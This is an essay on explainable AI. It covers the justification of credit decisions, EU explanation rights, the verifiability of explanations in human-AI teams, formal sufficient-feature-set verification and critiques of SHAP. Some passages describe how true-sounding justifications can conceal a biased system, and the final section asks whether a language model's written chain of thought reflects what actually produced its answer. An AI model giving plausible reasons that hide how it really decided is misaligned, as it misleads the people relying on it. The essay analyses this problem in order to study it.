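According to Hadfield, the applicant wants a reason that the community's rules permit, such as "We decided it wasn't profitable to lend to you." The rules don't permit the bank to decide based on the applicant's race, the applicant's failure to bribe the officer, or a poker game in which the officers used loan applications as chips. If the bank assessed profitability in good faith, the applicant has little use for the mathematical details of how it weighed each part of the credit history.

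Under Biran and Cotton's definition, a justification need not describe how a decision was made, but a lender's justification must say something about that. A lender may refuse an applicant because of race even when the applicant really would be unprofitable. The permissible ground is then true but played no part in the refusal. Hadfield allows for such cases by saying that causes matter when a rule makes them matter. An honest justification for refusing a loan must therefore be faithful to the actual decision in at least one respect, by showing that it did not depend on a forbidden ground.

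*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) makes a similar argument using an older distinction from the philosophy of science. The *context of discovery* is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the *context of justification* is the argument that supports it. A judge may reach a verdict partly through intuition or mood, but the written judgment has to rest on evidence and law. Górski places attribution scores in the context of discovery. A borrower, however, needs the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them to the result. Górski compares a credit score to an expert's testimony in court. Polish judges usually follow the expert, but they cannot justify a ruling merely by citing the expert's conclusion.

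The comparison with judges offers limited reassurance because a judge's reasons are easier to check. An appeal court can examine the judge's argument and overturn the ruling if the argument fails, whatever the judge's private motives were. A borrower told that a loan would be unprofitable usually has no data to check this.

One response is to require a justification for the whole system before anyone uses it. Hadfield describes work on a licensing procedure that would allow an automated system only if human managers could adequately justify its decisions. The procedure might or might not require attributions or similar explanations. European data protection guidelines that Górski cites similarly call for an explanation of which categories of data a system uses, why these are pertinent, how the system builds a profile of a person and why that profile is relevant to the decision.

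This approach suits lending, where a bank often judges a person as a member of a category. If the bank refuses everyone whose estimated risk of default is above 10%, it can justify the limit, the choice of data and the accuracy of the estimates for all applicants at once. (People disagree about whether a good record in tests would be enough justification.) But a sound policy does not help a borrower whose file contains a stranger's debts, so each applicant also needs to know which facts the bank used and be able to correct any that are wrong.

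### What EU law requires

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever used the system must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

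Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive does. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, so its practical use before then is uncertain.

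Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. Consumers can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask for a review. National laws that implement the directive apply from 20 November 2026.

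The wording resembles that of the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that explaining how far changes in the personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority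 or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

The ruling therefore requires an accurate account of what influenced the decision, but a customer could receive everything the Court described and still not know whether the agency's criteria were good. Górski argues for a broader reading of the right to an explanation that includes a legal justification. Article 18(3) of the directive does set a standard for a lender's grounds, because it requires the assessment to use relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. A borrower could use this to challenge a score that depended on, say, their friends on a social network.

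Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

### Justifying a racist system

Anyone who has to justify a decision after the fact can look for whatever reasons sound best. Górski suggests that a language model could draft justifications for lenders, but warns that the drafts might only seem convincing. Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, measured the extent to which a dishonest decision-maker could justify decisions without stating anything false.

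Zhou and Joachims used public records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, whom the risk-assessment tool COMPAS had scored for their likelihood of reoffending. They used the records of 4,937 people as a reference and those of another 1,235 as test cases. They then compared four ways of labelling the test cases as high or low risk. One used COMPAS's labels, one ranked people by race, one was always right and one was random.

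Each justification was a statement about people who shared certain facts, for example that those facing a felony charge after two juvenile felony convictions reoffend significantly less often than the whole group. It could mention up to three facts about the person's criminal record or current charge, but not race, sex or age. It also had to pass a test of statistical significance on the reference records, so the person could confirm it. Zhou and Joachims call these justifications verifiable, but the person can verify only the statistic, not whether the decision is right.

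The program searched every combination of facts for statements that passed. With so many comparisons, some statements will pass by luck. Others may be real, because the same person can belong to one group that reoffends more than average and another that reoffends less. For 850 of the 1,235 people (69%), the program could justify either label. It could justify 88% of the racist system's decisions, compared with 92% for the system that was always right.

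Zhou and Joachims next asked whether people could expose the racist system by pooling their cases. They gave each person a single justification and measured its "sufficiency", the share of all the people it fitted who had received the same label. For example, if a justification for a high-risk label fits 50 people and the system rated only 30 of them high risk, its sufficiency is 0.6. The table gives averages, first for the official justifications and then for ones that auditors might write themselves, which could also mention race:

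| System | Decisions justified, without race | Sufficiency without race | Sufficiency with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 92% | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Racist | 88% | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Always right | 92% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random | 83% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In every system, the pooled justifications often contradicted one another. Even when the labels were all correct, about a third of the people who fitted a typical justification had received the opposite label, because such short statements cannot include everything that matters. Zhou and Joachims found no obvious threshold below which an auditor could call a system dishonest.

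Allowing race raised the racist system's sufficiency from 0.62 to 0.92 but barely changed the others'. Auditors could make this comparison with only the case records and the decisions, without official explanations. Zhou and Joachims therefore argue that access to such data may do more to expose an unfair system than a right to an explanation.

The simulated system's bias was easy to detect, however, because it ranked people by race alone. A lender that gave race a small weight, or used postcodes in its place, would produce a smaller rise. Zhou and Joachims regard small rises as ambiguous, so the increase from 0.67 to 0.69 for COMPAS does not establish whether it discriminates by race.

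## Which explanations let a person check a decision?

Zhou and Joachims's justifications let people confirm a statistic, but not the label it supported. A verifiable explanation lets a person check the decision itself with reasonable effort. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that when a person has to accept or reject an AI's recommendation, an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets them check the recommendation. By "helps", they mean that it contributes to "complementary performance", where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

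### Mazes, birthplaces and film reviews

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI reports that a valid path leads from the entrance to the exit. A person who sees only this answer has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Some mathematical problems are similar. Colouring a large map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match can take a very long time, but anyone can check a finished map by looking at each border once. Tracing the maze path can confirm the AI's answer but can't refute it, because the maze may have another valid path even if this one crosses a wall.

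Two explanations of the same type can differ in whether they let a person check a decision. Fok and Weld compare two systems that both highlight text. One answers "Ulm" when asked where Albert Einstein was born, and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace. A reader can check the answer from that sentence alone. The other labels a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The highlights may accurately show what influenced the label, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. A reader has to read the whole review to discover that the label is wrong, so the AI saves them no work.

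An unfaithful explanation can still let a person check a decision. Suppose an AI guesses from the general look of a maze that it has a way out, and separate software then finds a path. A person can check the answer by tracing the path, even though it played no part in the guess. Fok and Weld compare this to people who solve a problem by intuition and work out the argument afterwards. They limit this claim to single decisions. Over many decisions, faithful explanations may help someone learn what the AI can and cannot do.

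As evidence, they list 29 results from published trials. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of these, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the others, the team did not do better than both of its members. These 21 include Biran and McKeown's trial, even though its written justifications helped people judge predictions. In the remaining three, the team did better than either alone, but so did people who saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing.

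There are only five successes, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. The tasks also differed, since mazes and trivia questions have definite answers that people can recognise, while many of the failures involved predicting things like income or reoffending. We therefore cannot use the list to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the task.

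### When rejecting answers helps

The doctor who accepted 90% of a model's correct answers and half of its wrong ones did better than the model alone. A general formula shows when this happens. Let a be the AI's accuracy, and h the person's accuracy in the cases where they reject its answer and decide for themselves. Let w be the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person rejects, and c the share of its correct answers that the person rejects. Then

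joint accuracy = a(1 − c) + h[ac + (1 − a)w]

The term a(1 − c) counts the correct answers that the person accepts. The rest counts the cases that the person takes over and gets right.

Take the same invented accuracies as in the doctor's case, 80% for the AI and 70% for the person. If an explanation leads the person to reject half of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones, joint accuracy is

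0.8 × 0.95 + 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 85.8%

If it leads them to reject 30% of both, joint accuracy is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 77%

This is worse than accepting everything the AI recommends. The explanation has made the person more sceptical but no better at telling wrong answers from correct ones.

Rearranging the formula shows how selective the person has to be. The team beats the AI only if

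w/c > a(1 − h) / [h(1 − a)]

With the figures above, the right-hand side is about 1.7, so the person must reject wrong answers at least 1.7 times as often as correct ones. If the AI is right 95% of the time, this minimum rises to about 8.1. An explanation that improved decisions with an older system could therefore worsen them with a more accurate one.

The formula assumes that the person is equally accurate in every case they take over, but the AI may tend to fail on cases that people also find hard. If the person gets only 40% of those right, the 85.8% falls to 82.8%.

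An AI that is usually wrong can still be useful if its explanations let a person check every answer. Fok and Weld imagine Avery, who sorts images into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy. Her AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let her tell when it is right. She accepts those answers and does the rest herself, which raises her accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

### The cost of checking

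People may not use a check that takes too much effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments on this with 731 people, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit. Its accuracy was usually 80%, close to the 83.5% people achieved in pilot tests. The main measure was overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, this path went through a wall.

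The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 mazes, but in 50 × 50 mazes it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by how people weigh effort. People can solve a small maze almost as easily as they can check a path through it, but in a large maze the path saves them a lot of work.

Other participants got the path as a list of words, such as "left, up, right", which contained the same information as the highlighted path but was harder to follow. These participants accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlights, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. On the large mazes, people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

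Overreliance fell to zero in a version where the path turned blue after crossing a wall. But only 15 people saw this version, and the software had to detect where the path broke the rules. An AI that could do this could have corrected its own answer. The other results are also limited because the stakes were low and the explanations always revealed the error.

Another approach is to make people think harder, for example by delaying the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Buçinca and others in which such measures made people accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones, so both w and c in the formula went up. The participants did not do significantly better than people working without an AI.

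### Trials with doctors

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps would help clinicians notice that a model was biased. As Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital clinicians judged whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician was due to see two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for instance, rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the chest X-ray. Without AI, accuracy was 73.0%, and the table shows how it changed, in percentage points:

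| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Even so, the heatmaps made no significant difference to the harm, although the confidence interval includes a benefit of up to 7.2 points. A clinician who saw the bones highlighted had to work out that the model was relying on age, decide that this was a poor basis for the prediction, and then make the diagnosis without help.

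Heatmaps also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. The surgeons' accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency heatmap, but the last increase was not statistically significant. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates the study as one of the more reliable in its field.

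Written explanations did better in a trial by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, in one of three forms: a diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. (Whether such steps reflect how the model reached its answer is a separate question.)

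| Output from GPT-4 | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Radiologists who repeated a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% for the top answer | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column reflect whether the explanation itself was correct.)

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step arguments help doctors catch the model's errors. The last column only partly supports this. Radiologists who read the arguments repeated far fewer wrong diagnoses than those who saw the list, but about as many as those who saw only a diagnosis. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes when it wrote out the steps, and the radiologists who read them were somewhat more willing to accept correct answers. These two differences could explain their advantage over the diagnosis-only group.

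The results still favoured the arguments after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's correctness. But the step-by-step format had no significant effect on cases where the three outputs were all right or all wrong. The groups were also small, with 23 to 30 radiologists each. GPT-4 alone did better than every group, so the trial did not show complementary performance.

### Four kinds of support

A path through a maze is unusually easy to check. Developers of other systems can offer support that people can check at least in part:

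| Support | What a person can check | Cost | What escapes the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source passage | Whether the text supports the answer | Reading the passage and enough around it to see the context | Errors in the source; other sources that disagree |
| Worked calculation | Whether each step follows | Redoing the arithmetic | Wrong inputs; an unsuitable formula |
| Evidence for and against | Whether each item is true and how much it matters | Examining every item and weighing them together | Missing evidence; missing options |
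| Comparable case | Whether the cases are alike in the ways that matter | Studying a second case | Unrecorded differences; better matches that the system left out |

A source passage takes little effort to check when it is short and the reader already trusts the source. But some people never open the source. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), an experiment on judging AI-generated answers about articles, excluded a participant's responses for any article whose PDF they had not opened. This makes sense in a test of how well the document helps people who use it, but a developer also needs to know how many people would skip it.

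An engineer can quickly confirm the calculation that the car with the emergency brake needs 29 metres to stop on a wet road, but this does not show that the coefficient of friction really is 0.4. On ice, where it might be 0.1, the car would need about 115 metres at the same speed.

Evidence for and against an answer is useful when the answer depends on a comparison. Suppose an AI recommends one of three maze exits as the closest to the start. Showing a path to that exit does not prove the recommendation is right, because another exit might be closer. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit would be enough for complementary performance. People could then compare the lengths, but they still could not tell whether each path was the shortest one to its exit. If the AI had missed a shortcut to another exit, its recommendation could be wrong without the drawing revealing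 the mistake.

Some systems of this kind present evidence about several options and make no recommendation, which forces the person to stay involved but takes more time and effort. More material doesn't always help. Parrish and others found that reading a single round of debate did not help people answer hard questions about long texts, a result that Fok and Weld list among the failures. The ranked list in the radiology trial also offered alternatives, and the doctors who saw it were the most likely to repeat the model's mistakes. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop looking for others. But the list put one diagnosis at the top, so the trial did not test evidence without a recommendation.

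A comparable case works best when people can see the features that matter. For example, a system that names the bird in a photograph could show similar photographs that experts have labelled. One of the three unclear results in Fok and Weld's list comes from a trial of this method for classifying images. A comparable case is harder to use for a loan, because two borrowers with almost identical files may not both repay.

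### Forecasts

A more general objection to asking for verifiable explanations is that many decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, depend on forecasts that can't be verified at the time. Fok and Weld accept this. They draw on psychological research about groups working on mathematical puzzles, where one member with the right answer can be enough if that person can demonstrate it to the others, whereas nobody can demonstrate in advance that a borrower will repay.

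It is a mistake to judge people's use of AI forecasts by the outcome. Researchers often call reliance "appropriate" if the person accepts the AI's correct answers and rejects its wrong ones. By this definition, if two applicants have identical files and only one defaults, a loan officer who accepted the same forecast for both was right to rely on the AI in one case and wrong in the other. Jessica Hullman objected to this definition in a discussion of her 2023 blog post, because it penalises people who correctly judged that the AI was more likely to be right than they were. A reply to her compares this to betting at even odds that a fair die will land on 1, 2, 3 or 4, which is a good bet even if the die lands on 5. Fok and Weld propose that people should rely on whichever party they can expect to do better, given the information they have at the time.

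People can still check some of what makes a forecast sound or unsound. A loan officer can confirm that the debts in a file belong to the applicant. The bank can also compare earlier forecasts with what happened. If it gave 1,000 past borrowers a 10% risk of default, about 100 should have defaulted. If 200 did, the estimates were much too low. This comparison tests the estimates as a group, so it cannot show which borrowers will default, and it may mislead if the economy has changed since then.

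Knowing when a system tends to fail can also be more useful than an explanation of the case at hand. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works well but can go wrong in snow. Experienced photographers know this and set the exposure themselves. A loan officer could likewise personally assess the types of applicant whose risk the system has often misjudged, if the bank has recorded how those loans turned out.

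## Can it be proved that certain inputs were enough?

A bank may be able to prove which facts in a borrower's file were enough for its model to refuse the loan, even though it cannot prove in advance that the borrower will default. For the emergency brake, the proof is short. Suppose there is an obstacle, the closing speed is high and the road is wet. The obstacle and the speed guarantee that the brake fires, because the formula gives the same output whether the road is wet or dry.

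A *sufficient feature set* makes this idea exact. Take a model f, an input x, and a region R of inputs that includes x. A set of features S is sufficient if

for every x′ in R: if x′ agrees with x on every feature in S, then f(x′) = f(x)

and if removing any feature from S would break this guarantee. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, uses the name "abductive explanation" for such sets. For models that output a number, he allows the output to vary by up to a chosen tolerance.

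With all three inputs on, the brake has two sufficient sets, {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. The obstacle alone is not enough, because the brake does not fire when the car is slow and the road is dry. Speed and wetness are not enough without an obstacle. The two sets also show that switching off x1, or both x2 and x3, would stop the brake from firing. Marques-Silva calls these groups of changes contrastive explanations.

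This brake had the same SHAP scores (0.458, 0.083 and 0.083) as a second brake that fired for any obstacle. The second brake has only one sufficient set, {x1}, which distinguishes it from the first.

Showing a single sufficient set of inputs can still mislead. If the dashboard shows "obstacle, wet road", the driver may conclude that her speed played no part, although the obstacle and her speed together would also have been enough.

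### Freeing one feature at a time

A simple procedure, the deletion algorithm, finds a sufficient set:

1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Choose an order for the features. Free the next one in that order, along with any that are already free.
3. Run a verifier, a program that determines whether any permitted change to the free features can alter the output.
4. If no change can, leave the feature free. If some change can, fix the feature again and add it to S.
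5. Repeat until every feature has had one turn.

Suppose we test the brake's inputs in the order x1, x2, x3. Freeing x1 allows cases with no obstacle, where the brake doesn't fire, so x1 goes into S. Freeing x2 makes no difference, because the obstacle and the wet road still fire the brake. Freeing x3 as well allows a slow car on a dry road, where the brake doesn't fire, so x3 goes into S. The result is {x1, x3}, but if x3 comes before x2, the result is {x1, x2}.

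The algorithm needs to check each feature only once. If freeing a feature can change the output, it can still do so after the algorithm has freed others, because freeing more features only adds possible changes. A model with 20 features therefore needs 20 runs of the verifier, whereas an exact SHAP calculation needs more than a million coalition values. However, a single run of the verifier can take a very long time.

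### How a verifier handles a neural network

An engineer can verify the brake by trying all eight combinations of inputs. Pixel brightness can vary continuously, so nobody can try every version of a picture. A verifier instead calculates limits on what the network can output.

The quantity of interest is the gap between the score of the network's chosen label and the highest score of any other label. If this gap stays above zero for every permitted change, the label cannot change. Suppose that in a tiny network the gap is

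1.5 − ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t)

where t depends on the free pixels and lies between −1 and 1. A quick estimate treats the two ReLUs separately. Each can be as high as 1, so the gap might be as low as −0.5, which settles nothing. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If t is zero or more, the second ReLU is 0 and the gap is at least 0.5. If t is negative, the first ReLU is 0 and the gap is again at least 0.5. The label therefore cannot change.

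Each split turns one problem into two, so the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Verifiers also search for a counterexample, a permitted change that alters the label, because finding one ends the run. A run with a time limit can therefore end with a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

If there is no answer, the deletion algorithm has to keep the feature. The guarantee still holds, but the set may include unnecessary features.

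### Digits, road signs and an aircraft

*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applies the deletion algorithm to image classifiers. It lets each free pixel change by at most ε, a fraction of the full brightness range. It frees pixels in order of sensitivity, starting with those whose replacement changes the network's confidence least. The algorithm can usually leave these pixels free, so the final set of fixed pixels tends to be smaller.

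The table shows averages for handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, and road signs, which have 1,024:

| Method | Digits: pixels in the explanation | Digits: seconds | Signs: pixels in the explanation | Signs: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX, sensitivity order | 181 | 175 | 357 | 854 |
| VeriX, random order | 294 | 157 | 384 | 814 |
| Anchors | 495 | 13 | 558 | 26 |
| LIME | 433 | 9 | 453 | 8 |

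VeriX gave the smallest explanations and is the only method in the table with a guarantee, but it took much longer. Wu and colleagues also overlaid each Anchors explanation on other images 1,000 times. Only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 sign explanations kept their label every time. This test was harder than the one VeriX passes, because another image can turn a black pixel white, while VeriX's guarantee covered changes of at most 5% for digits and 0.5% for signs.

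The size of the region, ε, strongly affects the explanation. For one handwritten zero, no change within an ε of 1% could alter the label, so every pixel was free and the sufficient set was empty. That result is correct, but it does not help anyone understand the label. As ε grows, the algorithm has to hold more pixels fixed.

Some of the fixed pixels were in the empty background. The explanation for a handwritten "1" included black pixels that would have led the network to classify the digit as an 8, 5 or 2 if they had been white. A person asked to mark the important part of the image would probably mark only the pen stroke.

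Wu and colleagues also tested a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the taxiway centreline using a camera on the right wing. For the six pictures they show, the estimates were off by 2 to 20 centimetres, compared with an average error of 82 centimetres on the test set. The explanations followed the painted lines but sometimes included the bottom middle of the picture, apparently because the network also uses the absence of the centreline there.

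They set ε to 5% and suggest that the estimate would therefore stay acceptable if the weather changed the brightness slightly. The proof does not establish this, because it assumes that the pixels in the explanation keep their exact values, and a passing cloud would darken those too. The proof also limits only how far the estimate can move from the network's original one, which may be wrong.

VeriX took about two minutes per image for a small taxiing network at an ε of 3%, and almost two and a half hours for a convolutional network.

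### Larger networks

Wu and colleagues handled networks with up to about 106,000 ReLUs by using a faster verifier that often returns no answer. On the digits, this type of verifier increased the average explanation from 181 pixels to 331, and a reader could not tell which of those pixels were necessary for the guarantee.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, address this by sorting the features into three groups:

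- *Invariants*: the verifier proved that changing these features together cannot alter the label.
- *Counterfactuals*: the verifier found a change that alters the label when it freed this feature.
- *Unknowns*: the verifier ran out of time.

They also leave the unknowns free during later runs, which gives the verifier more pixels to change and makes counterexamples easier to find. The table compares this approach with the ordinary algorithm on networks with about 230,000 ReLUs, with each run limited to 60 seconds. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles.

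| Images | Algorithm | Counterfactuals | Unknowns | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary | 0 | 452 | 4.0 hours |
| Digits | Unknowns left free | 207 | 249 | 1.2 hours |
| Photographs | Ordinary | 0 | 731 | 7.1 hours |
| Photographs | Unknowns left free | 467 | 266 | 1.8 hours |

The ordinary algorithm ran for hours on each image without finding a counterexample, so it didn't show whether any of the pixels it kept were necessary. The new algorithm found hundreds of them, but these figures are averages over only three images of each kind.

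The guarantee holds only if both the counterfactuals and the unknowns stay fixed, and for the digits these make up 58% of the picture. Which group a pixel falls into also depends partly on the verifier. In De Palma and colleagues' example with nine medical measurements, the ordinary algorithm proves that the eighth can vary freely. In the new version, the verifier runs out of time on the seventh measurement and leaves it free, and the eighth then becomes a counterfactual.

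Their program, FaVeX, also saves time by testing many features at once and starting each search for a counterexample from the result of the last one. On a small network for photographs, this reduced the average time for an ordinary explanation from 468 seconds to 14. The savings were smaller on the large networks, even though special training had made them easier to verify. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that even the large ones are small compared with many in practical use, and that their tests covered only image classifiers built from ReLUs.

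### When irrelevant features get high SHAP scores

Sufficient sets also give researchers a way to test attribution scores. Call a feature *relevant* to an output if it belongs to at least one sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature should presumably not outrank a relevant one, but Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give simple models in which SHAP ranks them that way. One has two on/off features:

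| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both features are on, so the output is 1. The only sufficient set is {x1}, because the output is 1 whenever x1 is on. If each feature is on half the time, the expected output is 0.75 when neither is known, 1 when only x1 is known, and 1.25 when only x2 is known. The SHAP scores are

- x1: ½ (1 − 0.75) + ½ (1 − 1.25) = 0
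- x2: ½ (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25

The feature that guarantees the output scores 0, and the entire attribution goes to the irrelevant feature. In another of their examples, which has three features, the only relevant feature also scores 0, while the two irrelevant features score 0.083 and −0.5.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) explains that the outputs in such examples are chosen to make the scores misleading. In the two-feature model, for instance, the outputs must be −0.5 and 1.5 when x1 is off for the two parts of x1's score to cancel.

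The problem can also arise with yes-or-no outputs. For example, a car's warning light might come on when the car is not parked and exactly one of its three obstacle detectors is firing, which could mean that the detector is faulty. Suppose the car is moving and no detector is firing, so the light is off. The three silent detectors form the only sufficient set, since the light would also be off if the car were parked. If each input is on half the time, SHAP gives −0.120 to each detector but +0.172 to the fact that the car is not parked, so the irrelevant feature has the largest score. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) bases its argument on a decision tree that also has four on/off features, three of which form the only sufficient set.

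*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. It leaves to future research how common such functions are. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) found the same problem in classifiers trained on real datasets. The Shapley values looked more trustworthy on one dataset, where all but one of the features were relevant.

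*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the objection that other definitions of Shapley values exist, and replies that it uses a well-established one, from Lundberg and Lee among others. It also considers the objection that a fair test should use only the smallest sufficient sets, and replies that most of the examples have just one sufficient set, so the results would be the same. It adds that SHAP scores also fail to match the changes that would alter the output. In the two-feature model, the only way to change the output is to change x1.

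A stronger defense of SHAP is that its scores measure something else, namely how learning a feature's value changes the estimate of the output. Someone who does not yet know x1 should raise their estimate from 0.75 to 1.25 on learning that x2 is on, and SHAP correctly gives x2 credit for this. The examples therefore do not show an error in the calculation, but they do show that a high score does not prove a feature was needed for the output, and that a score of zero does not mean a feature can safely be ignored.

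Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's rule for sharing credit but basing it on sufficiency instead of the expected output. In a simple version, a coalition gets a value of 1 if fixing its features guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature model, x1 then scores 1 and x2 scores 0. The original brake's scores become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the second brake's become 1, 0 and 0, so the scores now distinguish the two brakes. This also requires a verifier, or some way of estimating its results.

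### Valid proofs of wrong outputs

A proof of sufficiency is about how the model behaves, so it is just as valid when the model's prediction is wrong. VeriX, for example, produces an explanation whether or not the network's prediction is accurate.

The brake's formula, for example, leaves out the distance to the obstacle. Suppose a car is moving at 2 metres per second on a dry road when a person steps out one metre ahead. The car could stop in about 30 centimetres, but x2 and x3 are off, so the brake does not fire, and the car hits the person half a second later. The low speed and the dry road were enough to guarantee that the brake would not fire, so the deletion algorithm correctly returns {x2, x3}, and the obstacle counts as irrelevant under the definition above.

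An engineer who reads this result as a rule has a good chance of noticing the danger, because the rule is that a slow car on a dry road never brakes for anything. The proof shows that the model always follows this rule, but she has to recognize that the rule is bad. It is harder to notice that the model has no feature for distance. A sufficient set can include only features that the model has, and "every possible input" means every combination of values of the three features that the designers chose.

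Suppose they add a fourth feature, x4, which is on when the obstacle is less than two metres away:

brake = x1 AND (x2 OR x3 OR x4)

The new brake fires for the person, with {x1, x4} as its sufficient set. The old proof was still correct for the old brake.

The brake also depends on its obstacle detector. If the detector mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, a verifier might prove that certain dark pixels were enough to switch x1 on. Such a proof can be impossible to interpret. A person can't look up or dispute a list of 181 pixels scattered across a digit, and checking the pixels in a different order would have produced a different list. Wu and colleagues suggest using an explanation's size as a rough guide to how far to trust it, because their smaller explanations looked more sensible. But a detector that had learned to respond to red tail lights rather than obstacles might also have a small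 explanation.

Sufficient sets are easier to read when the features have names, as in a loan application, but a lender can still choose which set to show. Suppose a model refuses anyone who was born abroad or has a low income, and an applicant fits both descriptions. Either fact is enough for a refusal. If the lender lets place of birth vary first, the algorithm returns only the low income. The applicant receives a valid proof that their income was enough, with no sign that the model would also have refused them for being born abroad. To rule out a hidden reason like this, a lender would have to prove that place of birth belongs to no sufficient set for the refusal.

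## Do the reasons a language model writes support its answer?

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, which a person can dispute more easily than a list of 181 pixels. The explanation may describe what produced the answer, give an argument for it, or do both. Like the lender's proof about low income, the argument can be valid and still omit something important.

### Two explanations of one photograph

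*Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016) makes this distinction for a system that answers questions about photographs. An *introspective explanation* reflects how the network decided, for example by showing that it focused on a certain region before answering "skiing". A *justification explanation* gives evidence for the answer, such as the person being on a snowy hill and wearing skis.

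The system worked in two stages. It first computed attention weights over the picture and chose an answer. It then took that answer as given, computed a second set of weights, and wrote a short text to follow the word "because". It had learned to write these texts from explanations people had supplied. In one photograph, the weights for the answer focused on the skis and legs, while the weights for the text focused on different evidence. Park and colleagues accept that the text may not reflect how the network decided. A reader can check the text against the picture, but the second stage would also write an explanation for a wrong answer.

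Current language models often write their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, a model might write that 5² + 12² = 169, so the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 30 cm. The steps come before the answer, but that order alone doesn't show that they produced it.

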